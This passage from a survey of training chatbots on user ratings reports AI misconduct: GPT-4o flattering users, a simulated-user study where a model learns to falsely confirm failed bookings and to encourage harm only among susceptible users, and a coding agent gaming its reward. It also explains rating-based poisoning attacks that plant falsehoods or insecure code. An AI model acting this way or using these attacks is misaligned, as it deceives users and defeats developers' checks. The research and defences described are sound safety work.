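The next version, BlenderBot 3x, applied user-level filtering to real ratings. Xu and colleagues first trained several versions of a reward model, using 94,428 thumbs up and down from users and 22,928 judgements from paid workers. They discarded all ratings from any user whose ratings differed too often from the predictions of a model that had not been trained on them.

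| Data used to train the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings, unfiltered | 80.7% |
| Users' ratings, filtered | 82.0% |
| Paid annotations | 88.8% |
| Paid annotations and filtered users' ratings | 89.2% |

Filtering removed about one error in fifteen, while switching to paid annotations removed more than two in five with a quarter as much data. Just 1,931 paid annotations reached 82.5%, slightly better than the whole filtered collection of users' ratings. Adding the users' ratings to the full set of paid annotations gained another 0.4 percentage points.

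This comparison favours the paid workers somewhat. The test consisted of messages on which three paid annotators all agreed, so it measured how well each model predicted the opinions of people like them. A user's sincere thumbs down for a dull reply may have counted as an error. The paid workers had also judged messages from both sides of the conversation, whereas users rated only the chatbot's. The eight-point gap between unfiltered user ratings and paid annotations therefore includes differences in taste and coverage as well as carelessness and trolling. Paid annotation has problems too, such as fraud, and Xu and colleagues used an entry test and other checks to maintain quality.

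The filter itself removed whole users, which worked less well than the combined filter against every kind of troll in SafetyMix. It may also have had too little data on each user. Conversations with any ratings contained only two or three on average, while each simulated user had supplied about ten labels. In the earlier example, where predictions clash with 62% of a troll's labels, they clash with both of two labels only 38% of the time, so a rule that removes people after two clashes out of two would miss most of those trolls.

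Xu and colleagues next used the reward model to label the chatbot's past messages, including the great majority that no user had rated. They then trained the language model to produce replies like the good ones and avoid replies like the bad ones. To discourage bad replies, they used Cringe loss, which takes each word fragment of a bad reply, picks another fragment to which the model also gave a high probability at that point, and trains the model to make the alternative more likely than the original.

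They compared several ways of using the data on a smaller version of the chatbot. The figures show how many of its replies the reward model rated as good. All but the first row also used extra public dialogue data, which made almost no difference by itself.

| Added training data | Replies rated good |
|---|---|
| None | 83.3% |
| All users' messages, for imitation | 79.0% |
| All the chatbot's own messages | 84.2% |
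| Messages with users' thumbs up or down | 85.1% |
| Messages labelled by a reward model trained on users' ratings | 89.5% |
| Messages labelled by a reward model that also used paid annotations and safety data | 90.4% |

Imitating the public made the chatbot worse, as the gaslight case would suggest, though the mismatch between how users and chatbots talk may also have contributed. The users' ratings helped much more when a reward model used them to label all the messages than when the chatbot learned from them directly. A single false thumbs up can teach the chatbot to repeat a message, while a reward model that has seen many similar messages may reduce the effect of the error. The final column is only a rough guide, since the reward model was scoring a chatbot trained on the reward model's own labels.

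For the full-sized model, Xu and colleagues therefore used human judges. They trained the model in three passes and dropped examples labelled good if they came from users who had sent unsafe messages. Paid workers rated 85.3% of the original chatbot's replies as good. The share rose to 88.7% after the first pass, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third. Members of the public gave a thumbs up to 3.47% of the new version's messages, compared with 2.12% of the old one's, and a thumbs down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%.

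The gain from 85.3% to 94.4% came from the whole procedure, including the paid annotations, a safety classifier and hand-written rules for catching repeated phrases and missing punctuation. Xu and colleagues did not train a full-sized version without filtering, so the filter's contribution is unknown. It was probably small, since filtering improved the reward model by 1.3 points. The paid workers also judged replies only in conversations that the researchers considered safe, so the 94.4% does not describe how the chatbot handled trolls.

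In hostile conversations, learning from ratings did not make the smaller chatbot safer. In the most adversarial group, 64% of the original's replies were safe, compared with 60% after training on the reward model's labels. Xu and colleagues suspect that the labels reflected general quality much more than safety, and that some replies labelled good were unsafe. The share of safe replies rose to over 99%, with almost no loss in general quality, when the researchers replaced unsafe replies in the training data with polite refusals that mentioned the topic and trained the model not to use those refusals in harmless conversations. When they used a single stock refusal and did not train the model to avoid it in harmless conversations, the chatbot gave it far too often, and the share of replies that the reward model rated good fell to 40%.

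The hostile conversations were still useful once people other than the trolls had labelled them. Xu and colleagues added annotated messages from the public website to the training data of their safety classifier. Its score on such messages rose from 51 to 98, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines the share of unsafe messages caught with the share of warnings that are correct. Part of that rise reflects a low starting score, because the old classifier had been running on the website and the unsafe replies in the data were ones it had missed.

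All of this was a single round of learning. The three training passes used one collection of conversations, mostly with the older chatbot, and neither the real trolls nor the simulated ones in SafetyMix could adapt to the filters. Ju and colleagues did not study whether errors would build up or correct themselves over many cycles of release, rating and retraining. Gaslight trolls give some reason to expect a build-up, because any false labels that pass the first filter help train the next classifier, which is then used to filter labels in the following round.

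## ChatGPT: an update shaped by user ratings and withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter its users. The company withdrew the update within days. Part of the training had rewarded the model for replies that users marked with a thumbs up. Trolls can also rate replies, but OpenAI mentions none in either of its two accounts of the episode, and most raters were presumably sincere.

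### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the staff had seen enough of this behaviour to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April.

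OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, some based on whether a reply is correct, helpful or safe, and others on whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and brought in fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

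OpenAI did not publish the weights, but invented numbers can show how this might happen. Suppose an honest reply beats a flattering one by 0.4 on the primary signal, and the flattering one leads by 0.6 on the thumbs signal. If thumbs make up a quarter of the total weight, the honest reply still wins, by 0.30 to 0.15. If a second new signal with the same bias makes up another quarter, the flattering reply wins, by 0.30 to 0.20. A team that tested each new signal separately would have missed the problem.

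It is uncertain how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with the same update without the new signal. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described thumbs ratings as one of the ways it teaches its models in general, so they may have influenced earlier versions too. There were also signs of trouble before April. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that in March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a stream of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The April update can't have caused those conversations, though it may have strengthened an existing tendency.

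### Good test results and uneasy testers

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers who chatted with the model said it "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify flattery as the problem. No test in the release process measured flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

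The A/B test was a poor check on this change because one of its measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had just been trained to improve. OpenAI would have seen more approval whether the model had become more useful or more flattering.

OpenAI also looked at usage, but people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. The Decoder's summary of the Times investigation reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success. Another summary, Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, says that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had raised concerns but that the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

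After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to try some models on volunteers before release, to announce even small updates along with their known limitations, and to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It did not say that it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Letting testers' judgement block a release is probably the most useful change, because only the testers had noticed anything wrong. Volunteers may enjoy flattery as much as the users in the A/B test did, and long-term satisfaction will help only if OpenAI can measure it by something other than how often people return.

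### Who rates, when, and what they cannot check

Meta's researchers have published more than OpenAI about which replies people choose to rate. Han and colleagues found that hearts on replies from Meta's chatbot clustered in emotional conversations with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. This gives some uses far more influence than others. For example, if emotional conversations made up 10% of replies and got hearts ten times as often as the rest, they would account for 53% of the hearts. When the researchers trained a model to get hearts, the largest increases came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

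A reward model can also learn which users tend to give good ratings instead of what makes a good reply. Meta found that in *CharacterFlywheel*, its system for social chatbots, the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image requests, so its models could predict reactions by recognising the type of conversation. The models also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier on, which is a poor guide to the quality of the latest reply. Satisfied users may not rate at all. Cobot's most devoted trainers, for example, gave less feedback over time.

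People tend to click as they leave, which helps explain why the model that Han and colleagues trained on hearts said goodbye more often. In their data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the model with the largest weight on hearts. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one.

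People also tend to rate advice before they have acted on it. Someone who asks whether to leave a job can rate an encouraging answer highly straight away, but may need a year to find out whether the advice was good.

Users often can't tell whether the reply they are rating is true, because people who ask a factual question usually don't know the answer. Han and colleagues found that users gave hearts to factual answers that seemed correct, and that the reward model trained on those hearts was poor at telling true answers from false ones. The model also sometimes marked down justified refusals, since few people reward a chatbot for refusing a request.

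The filters that Meta tested for BlenderBot 3 would do little about this. If most people enjoy praise, their ratings agree with each other, and the few users who give flattery low ratings look suspicious.

### Learning from what users do next

Developers can avoid depending on the few people who click ratings by using implicit feedback, meaning things people do during a conversation without intending to rate it. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, looked for such signals in 3.1 million of BlenderBot's messages to the public. They trained one classifier to predict whether a user would reply, others to predict whether the reply would be long, and others to predict whether it would be both positive and at least five words long. A smaller version of BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate responses to each message, and a classifier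 picked the one with the best prediction.

Five paid workers voted on each pair of replies, comparing the chosen reply with the original chatbot's. A separate language model, which agreed with the researchers more than 90% of the time, labelled replies as controversial, unfriendly or seeking information. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons the new reply won minus the percentage it lost.

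| Predicted reaction used to choose replies | Lead over original | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeking information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| User replies at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| Reply of 5 words or more | +5 | 19% | 9.5% | 56% |
| Same, and not negative | +8.5 | 13% | 6% | 60% |
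| Same, and positive | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% | 41% |
| Same, and joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

Choosing messages that people would answer did not improve the chatbot, and it produced the most controversial replies. Pang and colleagues suggest that these may provoke users into replying once more. Choosing messages that would draw long answers won the most comparisons, but may have made the chatbot somewhat less friendly, since angry people can write long replies too. Choosing messages that would draw joyful answers did nearly as well and halved the share of controversial messages.

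The rounding suggests that each percentage comes from about 200 replies. With samples of that size, the rise in unfriendly messages from 9% to 12.5% could easily be chance, and the rise in controversial ones from 17% to 24.5% is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall to 8.5% is more convincing, but it is not necessarily an improvement because, as Pang and colleagues point out, a chatbot can also avoid controversy by avoiding serious subjects. The workers judged single replies, and no real users talked to the new versions, so the experiment can't show what happens when people get used to a chatbot that always tries to cheer them up. Selecting for joy would probably not have prevented the April update, because flattery often makes people happy.

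### Targeting the users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of repeatedly retraining a language model on user ratings. They started with a small model that its developers had trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, which also rated the replies as each user would. The researchers then trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations and used the retrained model in the next round.

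In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed out of their sight. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting them. The original model almost never encouraged these users, but the trained one did within a few rounds.

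In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. This is plausible in the booking experiment, where nobody could see the failure, but much less so in the temptation experiment, since many people would want the truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the temptation experiment with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. Background notes described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage the 2% and give everyone else sound advice, which earned approval from both groups. It did this even when the notes did not call anyone gullible.

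This kind of harm is hard to detect in averages. If a chatbot misleads 90% of the susceptible 2% of users, then 1.8% of all conversations go wrong, and someone who reads 50 at random has a 40% chance of seeing none of them. Ratings don't reveal the problem either, because the misled users are pleased with the chatbot. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as before training.

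Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, which worked only in part. Even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data, the harmful behaviour barely decreased, but scores on the standard tests improved. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking task, this stopped the false confirmations, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

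The users in these experiments were simulated. They gave the chatbot much clearer clues about themselves than most strangers would, and the susceptible ones reliably approved of bad advice. The result is good evidence that training can produce a chatbot that finds and exploits a small group when its members reveal themselves and reward harm consistently, but it does not show how often real users do either. Williams and colleagues do identify one real difference between users and paid annotators. Annotators usually judge replies to other people's messages, so the model generally has no information about them, whereas a user's own messages may show what that user wants to hear.

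### What paid panels miss

Han and colleagues argue that paid raters have limitations too, because experts apply the researchers' guidelines, which may not match what users care about. They also found that hearts were informative. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, their reward model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that each version received. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in a person's share of hearts on the first day went with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, while a similar rise in thumbs down went with 7% lower odds. These figures show that clicks reflect what people like, but the April update shows why developers can't assume that what people like also serves them.

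The *CharacterFlywheel* team used real conversations without trusting users' ratings of them. Trained annotators did most of the judging, largely on conversations from public use. The team also trained two copies of the same chatbot, one on recent users' messages to its latest version and the other on messages to older versions. In a live test, people who used the first copy used it 10.6% more than those who used the second, so annotators working only with old conversations would have missed whatever made the difference.

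Public use also revealed a failure that one of the team's scores had missed. A reward model for public conversations scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, an unusually large margin. A second reward model, for internal test conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. When the public tried version 12, use per active person fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning that the chatbot has learned to exploit the scoring. OpenAI's user data similarly conflicted with its testers' judgments, but in that case the user data were misleading.

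### Accepted and rejected suggestions

User behaviour is a better guide when people can check what they are offered and have a practical reason to reject bad work. Cursor, a program for writing code, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key or ignore by typing on. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company behind Cursor began training its model on these choices in 2025, when the model was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

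Bad suggestions distract people, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. Suppose the developers want it to make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance, p, is above some threshold t. They can give a reward of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion, −t for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. The average reward for making the suggestion is then

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 25%, acceptance earns 0.75 and rejection costs 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Cursor's actual reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further edits elsewhere.

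The training method needs reactions to the current model's suggestions, because each update changes what the model would suggest. Cursor therefore released new versions throughout the day, taking one and a half to two hours to release each one and collect the data for the next step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01).

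This feedback avoids some of the problems with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Everyone who sees a suggestion responds to it just by continuing to work, so the data doesn't come only from people who choose to rate. But a lack of response is still ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of Cursor's approach that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds or makes another edit. It would therefore record a rejection when a programmer had only looked away to answer the phone.

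A programmer may also accept code too early and delete it a minute later. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for the company's own coding assistant and a 20% rise in the number of characters that people both accepted and kept. The second measure excludes code that people accept and then delete, but it doesn't account for hidden bugs that surface months later.

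### Training a coding agent every five hours

In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that developers can simulate a programmer's computer quite well, but not the programmer. So they train Composer on real users' responses and release an improved version as often as every five hours, after running automated tests for serious faults. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often than before, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

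Composer also learned to avoid bad scores. At first the developers discarded every example in which it had sent an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so it avoided the penalty for failing. The developers fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. The developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. By contrast, the *CharacterFlywheel* models trained on thumbs ratings undervalued such questions.

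Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more opportunities to cheat, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with because people trying to get work done will not put up with it. This argument is reasonable for code that fails to run, weaker for code that runs but contains a security flaw, and weaker still for a chatbot that tells people their plans are brilliant. As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect users to respond less often but to judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Those judgements should be more informative if users can still tell whether several hours of an agent's work are correct.

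## Poisoned ratings: how much harm a few contributors can do

Most of the users whose ratings shaped ChatGPT's April 2025 update presumably rated sincerely, but a troll can use the same buttons to change what a chatbot tells everyone else. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested how much an attacker could change a language model using only an ordinary user's account. After training on 200 of the attacker's ratings, the model answered half to two thirds of test questions by choosing the statement that an invented animal exists.

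### An attacker who can only ask and rate

Earlier research on poisoned preference data usually assumed that the attacker could write both the prompts and the replies in the training set. A chatbot's users can only write prompts and rate the replies. Hillel and colleagues limited their attacker to these two actions and assumed that the company periodically retrains the model on users' ratings.

The attacker gets around the restriction by finding prompts that the model sometimes answers with the falsehood and sometimes with the truth, which can happen because language models choose their words partly at random. The attacker then rewards the falsehood and marks down the truth. The attacker can't reward a falsehood the model never produces, and rewarding one it always produces would change little.

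Getting a model to produce both kinds of reply was not difficult. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false one in 43% of tries, and two small open models did so in 47% and 68%. Hillel and colleagues did not retrain GPT-5, so its result shows only that a strong model can supply the replies an attacker needs.

In the main experiment, researchers retrained Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated replies. The attacker supplied 10% of the ratings, and the rest came from a public data set that stood in for honest users. The training method, KTO, uses a thumbs up or down on each reply instead of comparisons between replies.

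### What the model learned

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the animal in about 5% of two-option questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack. An attacker who could write the training examples directly raised this to 97%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the weaker version stopped the model from favoring the true statement but did not make it favor the false one. But the test questions did not repeat the attacker's prompts, so the effect had carried over to new contexts.

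The attack also worked on more practical subjects. The model chose a false but plausible financial headline 81% of the time, up from 34%. When the attacker promoted a line of code that switches off a security check, the model chose the insecure version 53% of the time. Scores on a short general-knowledge exam barely changed in any of these tests, so a developer who relied on such scores would not have noticed the attack.

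The results were much weaker when the model answered in its own words. When asked an open question about the invented animal, it gave its original answer in every test with up to 5,000 training items, even when 40% were poisoned. With 10,000 items, half of them poisoned, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers. The workshop poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives 11% for the animal and 8% for the headline, again with large amounts of data. The insecure code, however, appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 poisoned ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model can already do is easier than overwriting what it knows. The code result is the most worrying of the three because it needed few ratings and affected what users would receive.

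The 2026 version of *LLM Hypnosis*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, reports that the attack also works with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that skips the reward model. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but their DPO figures are only 11% on two-option questions and 5% in open answers.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a similar gap between preferring a reply and producing it. The experiment used DPO with 10% poisoned comparisons to train two models to criticise AI whenever the subject came up. Both learned to rank the poisoned reply above the clean one in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but on new prompts one model criticised AI 30% of the time and the other 7%. A two-option test can therefore greatly overstate how often users would see the falsehood.

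### Why honest ratings dilute so little

It seems natural to expect that a large honest crowd would drown out a troll. Hillel and colleagues tested this by keeping 1,000 poisoned items about the false headline and raising the number of clean ones from 2,000 to 10,000. The poisoned share fell from 33% to 9%, but the attack's success rate fell only from 85% to 73%. (The paper's text describes the most diluted mixture as 1 to 100, which would mean even fewer poisoned items.)

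Dilution helped somewhat more than those two figures suggest. Without poison, the model chose the false headline 27% of the time after training on the smaller clean set and 32% after the larger one. The increase caused by the attack therefore fell by nearly a third, from 58 percentage points to 41, while the poisoned share fell by almost three quarters.

The honest ratings did little to counter the attack because they were about other things. When 100 people vote on the same pair of replies, a troll has to overcome everyone else's opinion of that pair, but hardly anyone else rates replies about an invented animal. Suppose a chatbot collects a million ratings, 20 of which concern a small company. Someone who adds 50 false ratings about that company supplies 0.005% of all ratings but 71% of those about the company. Collecting more ratings on other subjects would not reduce that 71%.

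If this explanation is right, a lie about a famous person should be harder to plant than one about a local shop, because many users would ask about the famous person and give the lie low ratings. The experiment did not test this, because its clean data came from a general collection rather than from people who rated the same subject honestly.

### Numbers, shares and larger models

Souly, Rando and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained from scratch on ordinary text (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked on every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only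 0.00016% of its training data.

They then fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on a mixture of clean examples and examples of obeying harmful requests that contained a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. These attackers could write the training examples themselves, which an ordinary chatbot user cannot do. Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to remove the response. In a related test, further training on clean text weakened the effect, but slowly.

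Studies of poisoned preference data show no simple relation between a model's size and its resistance to attack. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 language models and found that larger ones were not always more resistant, and that the effect of poisoning depends on the poisoned share of the data. This doesn't contradict Souly and colleagues, because in a data set of fixed size, the share and number of poisoned examples rise together. *DPOison-VL* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, reports successful attacks with 2% of the preference data poisoned. Of two related models, the one with 2 billion parameters was easier to attack on one task and the one with 8 billion on another.

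Some evidence suggests that larger models lose more of the effect of poisoning in later training. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), comments planted in public discussions made models favour one name over another. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of this bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. All of these models are far smaller than a commercial chatbot. None of the four studies repeated the ratings-only attack on a larger model, so its strength at that scale is unknown.

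### Finding the false ratings

The experiments in *LLM Hypnosis* had no filter and no limit on how much one person could contribute. The single attacker supplied a tenth of all the training data, which would be extraordinary in a service with millions of users. Two hundred ratings on the same obscure subject from one account should also be easy to spot. If a company counted at most five ratings per account on any subject, the attacker would need 40 accounts for all 200 to count. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not evaluate the safeguards commercial systems may have.

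User-level filters like the ones Meta tested for BlenderBot 3 may work poorly on a user's ratings of a subject that nobody else has rated. Methods that estimate each person's reliability have a similar difficulty. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes one for preference tuning that gives more influence to consistent annotators. The method needs several people to judge the same item, but its developers found very few public data sets with such judgements, and only one of the two they used identifies the annotators. In a private chat, normally only the user who received a reply can rate it, so the company would have to pay other people to judge a sample.

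The attacker's subject appears in the ratings, which gives developers one advantage against this attack. After each update, they could compare the old and new models' answers to prompts that attracted unusual clusters of ratings. General test scores would be much less useful. In *SAFER* (2025), researchers flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels used to train small reward models, choosing the ones most relevant to safety. The models became substantially worse at judging safety, while their chat scores held up. The researchers chose the labels by examining features inside a reward model, and used the same technique to find and remove bad labels. But checking labels may not be enough, because the attack in *DPOison-VL* worked through image changes too small for people to see.

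Filters also affect honest contributors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data. This reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of those annotators may have been careless, but others may have found the questions hard. A company that filters out trolls therefore also decides whose judgements of harm to count.

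### A limit on the total damage

Another approach is to prove how much harm a given number of false answers can do, whoever sends them. The usual measure is regret, the total reward an agent misses by not following the best policy from the start. If the best policy earns 10 points per attempt and an agent earns 7, 8, 9 and then 10, its regret is 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6. For K attempts,

Regret(K) = Σ [ J* − J(π_k) ]

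where J* is the value of the best policy, J(π_k) is the value of the policy used on attempt k, and the sum runs over all the attempts.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that receives one human comparison after each attempt, between that attempt and a fixed reference. An attacker sees the honest answer and can reverse it, but at most C times in total. They prove that, with high probability, their method's regret is at most of the order of

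(d/κ) √(K/α) + dC / (κα)

leaving out constants and slowly growing factors. Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and κ is smaller when people's answers depend only weakly on real differences in quality. The number α is 1 if only the average result matters. The agent pays the first term even when everyone is honest, because it has to learn. The second term is the penalty for false labels, and it grows in proportion to C, so twice as many lies can do twice as much damage.

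The table shows the average regret per attempt if α, d, κ and the omitted constants are all 1.

| Attempts | 50 false labels in total | 1% of labels false |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

A fixed number of false labels matters less as the agent keeps learning. But if trolls always supply 1% of the labels, the average never falls below 0.01. In *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, Di, He and Gu (2024) studied a simpler problem, in which decisions don't affect later situations. They proved that no method can avoid a penalty proportional to C, the number of false labels, roughly because an attacker can make a bad option look good until the false labels run out.

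This is compatible with *LLM Hypnosis*, where extra honest data helped so little. Regret is a total over everything the agent does, so if one question in 100,000 concerns the invented animal and the model always gets it wrong, the average loss is tiny, even though everyone who asks that question is misled. The agent in the theory also receives a comparison for each thing it tries, and most of these comparisons are honest, so it has a chance to discover its mistakes. But a chatbot's users choose what to ask and whether to rate the answer, so the troll may be the only person who rates answers on an obscure subject.

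A good average can also include rare disasters, so Ni and Lai allow for agents whose worst results matter most. With α at 0.2, only the average over the worst fifth of outcomes counts. The loss from learning with honest labels then rises by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of 5, while the loss from false labels rises by a factor of 5 because their effect can fall on the outcomes that count.

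### Giving less weight to unfamiliar comparisons

Ni and Lai's method, which adapts an idea from Di and colleagues, limits how far any one label can move the agent's estimate of the reward. A label has most influence when it concerns something the agent knows little about. Before each answer arrives, the program calculates an uncertainty u for the comparison and gives the answer the weight

w = min(1, χ/u)

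where χ is a threshold chosen in advance. With χ at 0.1, a familiar comparison with an uncertainty of 0.05 gets full weight, and an unfamiliar one with an uncertainty of 0.4 gets a weight of 0.25. Weight times uncertainty never exceeds 0.1, so C false labels can add at most 0.1 × C to the agent's margin of error. The drawback is that honest answers about unfamiliar things also count for less, and these are the answers from which the agent could learn most. Erskine and colleagues' agent, by contrast, sought labels for the actions it was least sure about.

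In a small simulation with 6,000 attempts and 20 false labels, this method had a regret of about 2,600 to 2,700, depending on the type of attack. A version that made the same allowance for false labels but weighted all comparisons equally had a regret of about 5,400 to 5,500. Ni and Lai also tried a method that treated every label as honest. It could have lower regret than the robust methods because it was less cautious, so on a task this small, protecting against the worst case could add more regret than the attacks did. But the less cautious method's margin of error failed to contain the true reward in two of ten runs with 60 false labels, and in all ten with 80.

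The guarantee also requires the operator to know an upper limit on C. If the operator sets the limit too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if they set it too high, the agent discounts honest answers unnecessarily. A public chatbot's operator has no obvious way to find the right number. The theory also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is far simpler than what a language model learns.

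### Dropping the most influential comparisons

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) applies a related idea to a data set that is already complete, in which an attacker has reversed at most C of the N comparisons. In the simplified language models the paper analyses, reversing a comparison changes its effect on the model by an amount that depends on how different the two replies are, not on which reply the label favours. The developer can therefore calculate each comparison's possible influence before training, without knowing which labels are false. One version of the method drops the C most influential comparisons, and another keeps them but gives them less weight.

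Suppose there are 1,000 comparisons and the attacker can reverse 50. The 50 most influential each have an influence of 1, and the rest have at most 0.2. With no defence, the attacker can shift the average influence on the model by up to 50/1,000, or 0.05. If the developer first drops the 50 most influential comparisons, the attacker can shift it by up to (50 × 0.2)/950, or about 0.01.

But dropping the comparisons also changes the training when every label is honest. By the paper's general formula, this change could be up to 0.06 in this example, more than the attack could have caused. The defence therefore improves on doing nothing only if the actual change is below about 0.04. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, and found that dropping comparisons helps most when the attacker has concentrated on the most influential ones. The most influential comparisons are also those between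 the most different replies, so dropping them removes some of the most informative examples from an honest data set.

### Several biased sources

Labels can also be wrong because the people or programs that supply them share a bias. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study an agent that receives M labels after every attempt, each from a different source. A source may differ from an ideal judge in how likely it is to prefer one result to another, but these differences can add up to at most ω over all K attempts. Their method has a regret of the order of

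√(K/M) + ω

and they prove that no method can do substantially better.

Adding sources reduces only the first term. Suppose each source is off by one percentage point on every one of 10,000 attempts, which makes ω equal to 100. Ignoring constants, the regret is about 200 with one source, 120 with 25 and 110 with 100. No number of sources could bring it below 100.

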